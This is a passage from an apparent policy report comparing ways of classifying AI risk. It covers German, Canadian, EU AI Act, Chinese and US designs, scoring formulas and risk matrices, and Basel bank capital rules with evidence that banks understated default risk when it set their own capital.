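Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body appointed by the federal government, proposed five levels of potential harm in its *Opinion* of October 2019, four months before the European Commission's White Paper. Systems at the lowest level, such as the software in a drinks vending machine, would have no special duties. Systems with some potential for harm would owe the public transparency, and those with significant potential might need approval before use. Supervisors could demand a live interface to monitor fourth-level systems constantly, and the *Opinion* gives credit scoring by a company close to a monopoly as an example. The state would completely or partly ban the use of systems at the highest level.

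The level depended on the likelihood and potential severity of harm. Severity covered the importance of the rights at stake, the damage to each person, the number of people affected and the damage to society as a whole. The German commission assigned no points to these factors, so its scheme had graduated duties, as a scoring system would, but no formula for setting the level. A firm between the second and third levels could know all the factors and still not know whether it needed approval.

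Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, proposed a method for assessing risk under the AI Act. They argued that the Act sorts systems too coarsely by field of application, and borrowed a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The assessor describes a concrete scenario and considers the hazard, the people exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and how well anyone can respond. For recruitment software, the hazard might be that it wrongly rejects older applicants. Exposure is low at a firm with 40 applicants and high at one with 4 million. Applicants are more vulnerable where there are few other employers, and having a recruiter reread every rejection is a response that lowers the risk. Two employers using software under the same entry in Annex III can therefore get quite different results.

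*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces the use of scenarios in safety engineering to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who described a risk by what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Under their scheme, an assessor must say which event the probability refers to. Much of the room for manoeuvre in the AI Act comes from leaving this out. The drawback of scenarios is that someone has to choose them, and a provider that describes only mild ones will get a mild result, however careful the rest of its analysis is.

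China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, grades risk by where people apply a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. Annex III does not consider capability, so a crude program and a very capable one are in the same class if both rank job applicants. Under the Chinese framework, a product's grade could also rise as more people use it, even if its manual stayed the same. Like the German scheme, the framework sets out principles for grading and leaves the weights to later rules or to the judgement of whoever applies it.

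### What adding points does to a grave answer

Anyone who wants a number has to decide how to combine the factors. The simplest way is to add them, but this lets good answers offset terrible ones. Under the Canadian weights, a system that gets the worst possible answer to every question in the impact area scores 52 points, or 31% of the maximum. Unless it also does badly elsewhere, it is a Level II system, officially described as "moderate impact". Even the full 82 points for project, decision and impact together would leave it at 49%.

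The example is an extreme case, because in practice a system with such effects would probably also use personal information and score many points in the data area. But the individual weights support the same conclusion. In the version that Employment and Social Development Canada used, officials rated the effect on people's rights in four steps worth one to four points. Moving from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" therefore added three points, while connecting the system to other software added four.

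A subtler difficulty is that the numbers on such a scale show only the order of the levels. A very high impact is worse than a high one, but no one has established that it is worse by exactly one unit. Suppose system X has a very high impact on rights and little impact on health and income, while system Y has a high impact on rights and a moderate impact on the other two. If the four levels, from little to very high, are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, X scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and Y scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. If they are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8, X scores 10 and Y scores 8. Both scales keep the levels in the agreed order, but they rank the two systems differently.

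Defenders can answer that the choice of scale is a policy decision, and that a formula at least makes it visible. Some legal scholars prefer a scale that doubles at each step. The philosopher of law Robert Alexy suggested values of 1, 2 and 4 for light, moderate and serious interference with a right, so that serious interference counts for much more. This scale reduces offsetting but does not eliminate it, because four light interferences still add up to a serious one. No set of weights can express Dworkin's view of rights, which needs a rule that overrides the total.

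### What multiplying does to a rare catastrophe

Engineers usually multiply. The AI Act's definition of risk is nearly the same as the one in the international standards guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, and neither definition specifies how to combine probability and severity. The most familiar way is the expected risk, which Gasiola and colleagues write as

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E),

where P(E) is the probability of an event E, s(E) is its severity, and the sum runs over all the events that could happen. It is an average, in which each outcome counts according to how likely it is.

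The four invented systems below show what this does. Severity is in arbitrary units, and each system has only one possible harm.

| System | Chance of harm in a year | Severity | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Exam marker | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| Water plant controller | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Laboratory planner | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

With a threshold of 3, the first three systems are high-risk and the laboratory planner is not, although its worst outcome is 20 times as bad as the water plant's. Gasiola and colleagues describe this as a blind spot. Someone who cares only about averages may accept it, but averages are least reliable for rare, severe outcomes like this one. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the planner's expected risk is 10, which ties for the highest in the table. Hardly anyone could distinguish that probability from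 the one in the table for an event that has never happened.

Many organisations avoid exact probabilities by using a risk matrix, a table that gives a grade to each combination of a probability band and a severity band. (The IMDRF table for medical software looks similar but has no probabilities.) *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such tables can put risks in the wrong order. For example, a matrix might score probability and severity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 dividing low from high, and grade a risk low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. A harm with probability 0.7 and severity 0.05 then gets a medium grade. A harm with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 gets a low grade, even though its expected risk (probability times severity) is four times as high, at 0.14 compared with 0.035.

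Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than a random choice when the more severe harms are also less likely, as they often are. A typical matrix could also correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because many different risks share a cell. Finer bands would separate more of these risks, but would require estimates that assessors may not be able to give.

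Cox's test treats probability times severity as the correct answer. A regulator who thinks rare catastrophes deserve extra weight would reject that standard, and might accept that the harm with severity 0.7 outranks the one with 0.35. But that regulator would hardly accept that the trivial harm with severity 0.05 also outranks the one with 0.35. Any other way of ranking risks would need the same check.

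### Three ways to combine probability and severity

Gasiola and colleagues, writing in August 2026, do not think that the word "combination" in the AI Act has to mean a product. Expected risk is one of three readings they examine. The second is a balancing analysis, which also considers the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost providers, deployers and regulators. A system then gets the lowest risk class that still brings the balance to an acceptable level. This explains parts of the Act that expected risk cannot. For example, employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The permitted uses are just as intrusive and differ only in having a better purpose.

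In the third reading, the regulator assesses severity and probability in sequence. A regulator who lacks the staff to estimate everything could start with severity and study probability only for systems with a grave worst case. If the cutoff in the table above were a severity of 100, the shopping assistant would drop out, and the regulator would examine the other three. A regulator who started with probability and set the cutoff at 1% would instead discard the water plant controller and the laboratory planner without assessing how much damage they could do. Even if both regulators then applied the same formula, they would end up with different systems in the high-risk class.

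Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies the severity-first order and propose combining it with the balancing analysis. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, which has some exceptions, does not depend on how likely a mistake is. Annex III lists uses with severe effects, and a low probability of harm can lower a system's class only afterwards, when the provider seeks the exception for systems without significant risk.

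This order also has a practical advantage. Severity is hard to express in numbers when the harm is to a right. The European Commission said in its impact assessment that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. Some violations have been given one, as when an EU court awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully sent abroad. For the rest, Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking severity, as courts do when they decide that one right outweighs another. A ranking cannot be multiplied by a probability, but it is enough to draw a line and identify the systems above it.

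Almost any system has a terrible worst case if one is willing to imagine it. A spelling checker, for example, could delete the word "not" from a doctor's instructions. A severity screen must therefore limit which scenarios count, and setting that limit reintroduces a judgement about probability at the start, where it is less visible.

Gasiola and colleagues warn against letting firms choose the reading, whichever one a legislature prefers. Even after everyone has agreed on the event and the formula, there is a lot of room for choice. If a provider runs 1,000 tests and sees one harmful result, the observed rate is 0.1%. With so few harmful results, though, a conventional 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fits the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. With a severity of 1,000, the expected risk is 1 at the observed rate, 0.025 at the lower end and 5.6 at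 the upper end. If the threshold is 3, a cautious analyst could put the system in the high-risk class and an optimistic one could leave it out, without either falsifying anything.

They propose requiring estimates under several interpretations, so that a regulator sees both the upper and lower figures, and the probability per year as well as per conversation. This makes risk hacking easier to spot, although the law would still have to state which figure decides the class, and small firms would have to pay for the extra analysis. Canada's formula prevents this kind of risk hacking because the Secretariat fixes the questions, weights and arithmetic, so a department can get a lower level only through its answers.

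## The case for combining lists with exceptions, floors and regulator decisions

Canada's questionnaire has a fixed scoring formula, but the department answers the questions itself. Annex III is a fixed list, but the provider describes its own product. Because of this shared weakness, a third view holds that the form of the test matters less than who applies it, who can overrule the result, and what limits how low the result can go.

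One such limit is a floor, a simple rule that sets minimum obligations a firm's own calculation cannot reduce. Bank supervisors use floors to prevent large banks' own calculations from producing very low capital requirements. Under Canada's formula, a system can currently get the worst possible answer to every impact question and still be in Level II. The government could add a floor that puts a system in at least Level III, whatever its total score, if any answer about rights, health or income is "very high impact". A human would then have to make the final decision, however many mitigation points the system had. Officials would have a new reason to answer "high" when the truth is "very high", but a reviewer could concentrate on a handful of answers instead of all 65.

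The AI Act already combines a list with an exception, puts a floor under the exception, and lets a regulator overrule the provider.

### Four ways out of Annex III

Under Article 6(3), a system that matches an entry in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must meet at least one of four conditions. The examples come from the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026:

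| The system is intended to | Example that qualifies | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improve the result of a human activity that is already complete | Flagging contradictions in a finished piece of work | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
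| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Looking for inconsistencies in benefit checks that officials have completed | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Prepare for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

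In the European Commission's reading, the four conditions turn the open standard of "no significant risk" into something close to a second list. A system that meets one of them qualifies for the exception even if some risk remains, and the provider does not have to assess separately how dangerous the system is. The test uses no probability estimate, so a provider cannot get a better result by choosing a convenient estimation method. But the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, because the exception removes protections for fundamental rights.

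The exemptions are narrow. Software for a visa office may scan each file, convert it to text, put the pages into fixed folders such as "identity documents", and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it hides documents, ranks them in a way that evaluates them, or suggests what the official should do next. An official can still compare two pages marked as duplicates but can't notice a page that the program has removed.

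The exception applies only to the uses in Annex III, so a safety component in a lift or a toy stays in the high-risk class no matter how simple its task is.

### Why adding a human does not change the class

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by requiring a person to approve every result. Human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and high-risk systems must already have human oversight, so that oversight cannot also exempt them from the high-risk duties. How people use the output matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system only improves finished work.

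Suppose a recruiter receives 500 applications, and software ranks 50 of them at the top. The recruiter reads those 50 and chooses whom to interview. Formally, the recruiter has made every decision, but nobody has read the other 450 applications. An exemption for systems with a human decision-maker would cover this software, and almost any provider could easily qualify for it.

The draft guidelines treat connected systems as one. A module that would qualify for the exception by itself therefore loses it if the combined outputs materially influence a decision about a person in a listed use. The same applies to AI agents that act together towards such a purpose. A part keeps the exception only if it is separable and does not feed or structure the outputs that influence the decision.

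### Profiling as a floor

A listed system that profiles people stays high-risk whichever condition for an exception it meets, so the profiling rule works as a floor. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their work performance, health, reliability or behaviour.

Two examples from the European Commission show what counts as profiling. Customs software that judges the risk of a shipment from its container number, route and payment method does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods. Recruitment software that checks whether earlier hiring decisions were consistent could meet the condition on decision patterns. But if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling and stays high-risk, even though the people it evaluates are not the applicants.

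This floor is a major reason the exception stays small. Many entries in Annex III concern the evaluation of people, so the maker of software that ranks job applicants cannot leave the high-risk class by calling the ranking preparatory. The exception mostly covers clerical software used around such decisions. The floor also causes some over-classification, because even a harmless tool cannot use the exception if it profiles people.

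The floor still depends on the definition of profiling, which leaves some cases unclear. According to the draft guidelines, simply classifying people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, and it depends on the purpose. A program that sorts job applications into age bands might therefore count as a narrow procedural tool, even though a recruiter could reject every application in one band without reading it. Discrimination law would forbid that, but the AI Act's testing and documentation duties would not apply to the program.

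### What the provider must write down

Under Article 6(4), a provider that uses the exception must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and give the documentation to national authorities on request. Under Article 49(2), it must also register itself and the system in an EU database.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed deleting the registration duty to save firms paperwork. The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026 that this would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption without good reason. Parliament and the Council kept the duty. The EU's 2026 regulation leaves Articles 6(4) and 49(2) unchanged and shortens the registration form instead.

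Under the original form, the provider had to give its contact details, the system's name and intended purpose, whether the system was still on the market, the condition it relied on, a short summary of its reasons, and the countries where it sold the system. The amendment deletes the summary of reasons and the list of countries. In the recitals, which introduce the regulation, legislators still called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

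The shorter form makes both harder. A journalist will be able to see that the maker of a hiring tool relies on the condition for preparatory tasks, but not why the maker thinks it applies. An inspector in Portugal will not be able to tell from the entry whether anyone sells the tool there. The inspector can demand the full assessment, but the journalist and the rejected applicant can't. They will see even less of systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, because those entries go into a part of the database that is closed to the public, and they do not name the condition.

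### How a regulator can overrule the provider

Article 80 sets out what happens when a provider has wrongly declared a system exempt:

1. A market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to doubt the exemption evaluates the system against the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines. It can use the database to choose which systems to check.
2. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply and can set a deadline.
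3. If people also use the system in other member states, the authority informs those states and the Commission.
4. If the provider does not act in time, it faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

Deliberate misclassification brings a fine even if the provider then complies, so the written assessment matters as a record of what the provider claimed before anyone asked. With that record in place, the provider can't easily invent a better reason later, and if it gives an authority a misleading answer on request, it risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. But a careful-looking assessment also makes it harder to prove that a wrong exemption was deliberate.

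The European Union's 2026 regulation changed who can use these powers and reduced the maximum fines for some firms. The lower fine cap for small and medium-sized firms now also covers "small mid-caps", which are companies that have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized firm. For a company with 600 employees and a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties fell from €15 million to €3 million.

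For some systems, the regulation moved the decision from national authorities to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. If a company builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, or runs one inside a very large online platform, only the AI Office can supervise the tool. A national authority that suspects a wrong exemption can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to the system, and make a firm pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it ignores a decision. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day, which would exceed within hours the 300,000 that the firm in the earlier example saved by under-classification.

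The guidelines do not bind courts, but Article 80 requires authorities to use them, so their final wording will affect which exemptions authorities accept. The Commission extended the deadline for its consultation on the draft from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. In September, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, on its AI Act help site, still described the text as a draft. The final version appears not to have been published by 24 November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on the Commission's latest work on the Act.

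The European Commission notes in the draft that it may also change these conditions or add new ones by delegated act, the same way it would add uses to Annex III.

### Should firms judge their own exemptions?

The Commission's 2021 proposal listed uses without any exception, and industry groups complained that the list would catch trivial tools along with dangerous ones. For example, a program that converts CVs into a single format is part of the recruitment process but makes no decisions. A firm selling it might still have needed the quality management system that CEPS priced at €193,000 or more. The Council took up the argument in December 2022 and proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision.

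Parliament's position of June 2023 also allowed exemptions but gave the regulator an earlier role. A provider that thought its listed system posed no significant risk would have had to send the national authority a notification explaining why, and the authority would have had three months to object. The provider could have sold the system during those three months, but would have risked a fine if it had misclassified it.

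In the final negotiations that autumn, legislators moved towards the present design, in which the provider makes the decision and registers it without waiting for a regulator's answer. According to press reports, Parliament's own legal service warned in October 2023 that the filter left too much to developers' judgement, would create legal uncertainty, and conflicted with the law's aim of addressing the harm high-risk systems can cause. More than 100 civil society groups asked legislators to drop it. After the Act passed, the Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter argued more broadly in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that the Act relies too heavily on firms regulating and certifying themselves, has weak oversight, and contains far-reaching exceptions.

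Defenders of the exception can answer that even in the high-risk class, most providers under Annex III check their own compliance, and no outside body examines the product before sale. Abolishing the exception would therefore put the CV converter through a long procedure without adding an independent reviewer. This is a good but limited reply to the complaint that firms judge themselves, because a high-risk provider has to produce test results, logs and technical records that an inspector can examine later, while an exempt provider may have only its written assessment.

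A provider can also bypass the exception with less work than it takes to use it. A provider that admits its product matches an entry in Annex III and then claims the exemption must write an assessment and register. One that denies the match, for instance by calling its ranking software a tool for sorting files, does neither, and nothing will appear in the database. The database will therefore tend to list providers that checked their products against the annex, and authorities will have to find the others themselves.

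Parliament's 2023 design would not have solved this either, since it also relied on the provider to come forward, but someone would have reviewed every exemption that providers did claim. Suppose that providers in a country claim 1,000 exemptions a year, and that one review takes ten hours and has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong claim. Reviewing all of them takes 10,000 hours, or about six officials working for a year. Reviewing a random sample of 50 takes only 500 hours, but the chance of exposing a wrong claim falls to 2.5%, below the 6% needed to make cheating unprofitable in the earlier example. Six officials is not many for a large country, but a small one may struggle to find them. If overworked officials let the three months pass without reading a file, firms may treat the silence as approval.

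### Presumed high-impact uses in US agencies

The US federal government applies a similar design to its own use of AI. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced a 2024 memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memorandum classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as people's civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

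The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including running safety-critical parts of electrical grids, diagnosing patients, deciding on applications for benefits, and hiring federal staff. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition can rebut the presumption by giving written reasons to the agency's Chief AI Officer. For example, a veterans' hospital might use AI to put a radiologist's finished report into plain language for the patient. This use is close to diagnosis, but an official could argue that nobody bases a diagnosis on the plain version.

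This test is looser than the European one. Suppose a benefits agency weighs an AI score together with an interview and documents. An official could argue that the score is only one input and so not a principal basis for the decision. Under the AI Act, the system that produced the score would probably not qualify for an exemption, because it evaluates a particular case.

High-impact uses must meet minimum practices, such as testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal. An agency that cannot meet them must stop using the system, unless the Chief AI Officer waives a practice. To do so, the officer must assess the specific system and find in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB, and the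 agency must publish a summary.

A waiver lets an agency acknowledge that a system is high-impact and still skip a practice that would do more harm than good. Without that option, the agency has a reason to claim that the system was never high-impact, which would free it from all the practices and leave a false record of the risk. The AI Act offers less relief. An authority can let a high-risk system onto the market before its assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. A small provider that finds the duties too expensive can only claim that its system is exempt or stop selling it.

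The American design is weaker at overruling a claim. The Chief AI Officer works for the agency whose systems are in question, and OMB cannot fine another part of the government.

### Presumption, rebuttal and override

These schemes share a pattern. A list creates a presumption that a use is risky, the party responsible for the system can rebut this if it leaves a record, and someone else can review the result:

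| | AI Act | Parliament's 2023 position | US memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed risky | Uses in Annex III | Uses in Annex III | Uses on OMB's list |
| Who can rebut | Provider | Provider | Agency official |
| Record | Written assessment and register entry | Reasoned notification to the authority | Written reasons filed within the agency |
| Who reviews the claim | Public authority, if it has reason to doubt | Public authority, within three months | The agency's own Chief AI Officer |

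The presumption gives providers a reason to find out whether their systems influence decisions. Under the AI Act, a provider that doesn't know can't show that its system meets any of the four conditions, so the system stays high-risk. By contrast, the Canadian instructions for unanswered risk questions mean that not knowing an answer can lower a system's level.

A scoring formula could fit the same pattern. A legislature could presume that every system on a list is high-risk and let providers leave the class only with a low score on a published questionnaire. A floor would keep systems that profile people or could cause very severe harm in the class whatever their score. A firm would have to commit itself to dozens of specific answers, and an inspector who found a false one would have better evidence than a disagreement over the word "preparatory". But the questionnaire would take an honest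 firm more work than ticking one of four conditions, and the legislature would have to defend the weights.

All of these designs need reviewers. In the European Union's 2026 regulation, legislators said they were postponing the high-risk duties partly because national authorities were being set up slowly.

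## Bank capital rules: what happened when firms calculated their own risk

The AI Act's high-risk duties have no enforcement record yet, but bank capital rules have a long one. Banks have used a fixed list of risk classes since 1988, and since 2007 many large banks have calculated their own risk weights instead. Lenders also eventually learn whether a borrower paid, so they can check their risk estimates in a way that is rarely possible for AI systems.

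### A list with five weights

The Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common rules, published its first accord, Basel I, in 1988. A bank looked up each asset's risk weight in a short list and applied the 8% requirement to the weighted total. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, give typical entries:

| Risk weight | Typical asset |
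|---|---|
| 0% | Cash |
| 10% | Some claims on domestic public bodies, if the national supervisor chose |
| 20% | Claims on banks in OECD countries |
| 50% | Mortgages on homes |
| 100% | Consumer loans |

Loans to all companies also had a weight of 100%. Suppose a bank lends 10 million to a food producer with a 0.1% chance of default in a year, and 10 million to a property developer with a 3% chance. If a default costs 45% of the loan, the bank can expect to lose 4,500 a year on the first loan and 135,000 on the second. It charges more for the riskier loan, so the food producer pays 30,000 a year above the bank's funding costs and the developer pays 400,000. Both loans need 800,000 of capital, but after expected losses the first earns 25,500 a year on that capital and the second earns 265,000. A bank short of capital earns more by selling the safe loan and lending the money to another developer.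 Its reported capital ratio stays the same, although it is now much more likely to fail.

David Jones, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, catalogued such techniques in 2000. One was securitisation, in which a bank packages loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. Suppose a bank sells a package of 100 million but promises to absorb the first 3 million of losses. If it expects losses of about 1 million, it still bears nearly all the risk it had before. Under American rules of the time, it needed only 3 million of capital after the sale, instead of the 8 million it needed while it held the loans.

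Banks had a simpler way to avoid holding capital against credit lines. When a bank promised to lend to a company on demand, it had to count half of the unused amount as a loan if the promise ran for more than a year, and none of it otherwise. An unused line of 10 million needed 400,000 of capital if it ran for two years and none if it ran for 364 days. Banks therefore sold 364-day lines and renewed them every year.

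Loans to banks outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had a similar boundary, with a weight of 20% up to one year and 100% beyond it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2002 that the accord had contributed to the Asian crisis of 1997–98 by encouraging short-term lending between banks.

The banks did this without making a false statement. They changed what they owned and put every loan in the class the list gave it, so an inspector would have found nothing wrong.

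Government debt caused a different problem because its weight in the list was wrong. Basel I gave a zero weight to the debt of OECD governments, and European rules kept that weight for EU governments borrowing in their own currency. A bank needed no capital to buy 100 million of Greek government bonds, but it needed 8 million for a loan of the same size to a German carmaker. When Greece restructured its debt in 2012, private creditors lost 53.5% of the face value, and the losses helped to ruin the two largest banks in Cyprus. The zero weight for EU governments still stands. These governments are best placed to correct it, but they benefit from leaving it alone because they borrow from the banks that use the list.

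### The formula that replaced the list

The Committee published a second accord, Basel II, in 2004. It wanted to stop banks from swapping safe loans for risky ones, and its solution was to make capital rise with the risk of each borrower. Smaller banks mostly stayed with a "standardised approach", which resembled the old list and kept the 100% weight for companies without an external credit rating. Banks with approved risk models could use the "internal ratings-based approach", which works with four quantities:

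- the probability of default (PD), which is the chance that the borrower defaults within the next year;
- the loss given default (LGD), which is the share of the loan that the bank loses if that happens;
- the exposure at default, which is the amount the borrower then owes;
- the maturity, which is the time until the loan is due.

In the "foundation" version, the bank estimates only the PD and supervisors supply the other values, such as an LGD of 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan and a maturity of 2.5 years. In the "advanced" version, the bank estimates all four. The formula for a loan to a company is

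K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × A

Risk weight = 12.5 × K,

where K is the capital needed for each euro lent. It describes a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse.

N turns a position on the bell curve into a probability, and G does the reverse. G(1%) is −2.33, so a company with a PD of 1% defaults if its year is at least 2.33 standard deviations below average. G(0.999) is 3.09, which represents the bad year for the economy. R is a correlation that measures how closely companies' fortunes move together. The rules set it between 12% for the riskiest companies and 24% for the safest, on the theory that sound companies mostly fail in a general slump. The whole N term is the borrower's probability of default in the bad year.

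The formula then subtracts the ordinary PD, because banks are supposed to cover expected losses from interest income and provisions. Multiplying by the LGD turns defaults into losses. A adjusts for maturity, since a longer loan has more time to lose value. The factor 12.5, which is 1 divided by 8%, converts capital into a risk weight.

Here is the calculation for an unsecured corporate loan with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years:

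| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Probability of default in the bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in the bad year | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| Loss minus the expected loss | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity adjustment A | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| **Risk weight** | **92.3%** | **69.6%** |

The Basel Committee's table of examples gives risk weights of 92.32% for a PD of 1% and 69.61% for a PD of 0.5%. (Basel II originally multiplied the result by 1.06, so some published weights are slightly higher.) On a loan of €10 million, a bank that reports a PD of 0.5% instead of 1% needs about €557,000 of capital instead of €739,000. Every small reduction in the estimate lowers the capital requirement, whereas Canada's deduction helps a system only if it moves the system's score across a threshold.

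A bank can set capital for each loan separately only under strong assumptions. Glasserman and Kang (2014), in *Design of Risk Weights*, trace this approach to the economist Michael Gordy, who showed that it works in a model with a single common source of risk and a very large loan portfolio. A bank with many loans to one industry does not fit that model, but the formula gives its loans the same weights as those of a bank that lends across many industries.

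To win approval for a model, a German bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. But safe borrowers default so rarely that a supervisor can learn little from their records. Suppose a bank has 1,000 such borrowers for five years and two of them default. That fits a PD of 0.05%, at which the bank would expect 2.5 defaults. It also fits a PD of 0.1%, at which two or fewer defaults would occur about one time in eight if defaults were independent. The risk weight is 19.7% at the lower PD and 29.7% at the higher one.

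### The same company at two banks

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies what happened in Germany after Basel II took effect there in 2007. It uses the German central bank's register of large loans, which covers exposures of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 chose the model-based approach, and these banks held about half of the loans.

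Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each of the 45 banks had some loans for which its estimated probability of default (PD) determined the capital requirement and others with fixed risk weights. The banks had to report PDs for both groups. Between 2008 and 2012, the estimates for loans with fixed weights matched the actual default rate in the first year and were slightly too high afterwards. The estimates for the model-based loans were too low in all five years. They averaged 1.8%, while 2.1% to 3.0% of these loans defaulted each year.

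Because the two groups might have contained different borrowers, Behn and colleagues compared PD estimates for the same company in the same year from banks that had their loan in a model-based portfolio and banks that did not. A company has only one PD, because a default on one loan normally counts as a default on all of them. The banks whose capital depended on the estimate reported PDs 22% to 29% lower. Correcting this for a typical borrower with a reported PD of 0.38% would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

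The gap is larger when reported PDs are compared with actual defaults. Among the quarter of model-based loans with the lowest estimates, the average reported PD was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. Banks had €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending, but the actual default rate would have required €6.10. Behn and colleagues estimate that, across all the model-based loans, requirements for the unsecured part would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher. A recession ran through the start of this period, so even unbiased estimates would have fallen somewhat short, but the shortfall persisted through the recovery.

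To tell whether banks underestimated risk strategically or by mistake, Behn and colleagues looked at where the errors occurred, since honest mistakes should be no more common where they save more capital. They found that the underestimates were largest for the safest borrowers, where the formula is steepest and a small cut in the probability of default (PD) saves the most capital. Among banks lending to the same company in the same year, those with less capital reported lower PDs, as did those that depended more on lending for their income.

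The interest rates support the same conclusion. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on model-based loans and 7.9% on the others, although they reported the model-based loans as less risky. Presumably they knew that those borrowers were riskier. The interest rate sample was much smaller, however, and Behn and colleagues had to work out the rates from repayment records and company accounts.

When an existing loan moved to the model-based approach, its PD did not change significantly, which suggests that banks did not go back and lower the estimates on old loans. But PDs for loans made in the year after the reform underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than PDs for loans made in the year before it. Loan officers may have left unfavourable impressions out of the new estimates. Or each bank may have won customers whose risk its model happened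 to underestimate, because the bank with the lowest estimate can offer the best terms. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. They cannot rule out the second explanation, which does not require any intent to understate risk, though they think the interest rates count against it.

Supervisors missed the pattern, perhaps because inspectors examined one model at a time and did not see the interest rates. The underestimates were smaller for the very few German companies with an external credit rating, possibly because supervisors could compare the bank's figure with the rating agency's.

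### Fifteen banks and their shared loans

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and the biggest banks must report their own estimates of its risk. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. Because the banks were rating the same borrower at the same time, differences between the loans could not explain the gaps in their estimates.

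One bank's estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were on average 25% below the median estimate for each loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with lower Tier 1 ratios (core capital divided by risk-weighted assets) reported less risk. Their PDs were 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point by which the ratio was lower. Small differences in PD matter because, on an average loan, a cut from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the risk weight from 90% to 75%.

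Several innocent explanations would also produce a link between thin capital and low estimates, and Plosser and Santos tested them:

- Bold banks might both hold less capital and take a sunnier view of borrowers. But when they compared each bank with itself over time, its estimates still fell as its capital ratio did.
- Choosy banks might join only the loans that they consider safe. The link remained after controlling for how many of the loans a bank joined. It was even stronger for newly made loans at the banks that had arranged them, which had other reasons to take part.
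- Poorly run banks might have both thin capital and bad models. Incompetence should produce errors in both directions, though, and these ran mostly in one.

They also found that risk estimates from banks with little capital explained the interest rates those banks charged less well. The banks apparently set rates using information that they left out of their reports to the regulator.

Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with the median of several banks, which could itself be wrong, and did not check them against defaults. They can therefore show that some banks reported less risk than others, but not that any bank reported too little. The German design avoids this weakness. Some of the banks in their study were also still in a trial period, when the estimates did not yet set their capital.

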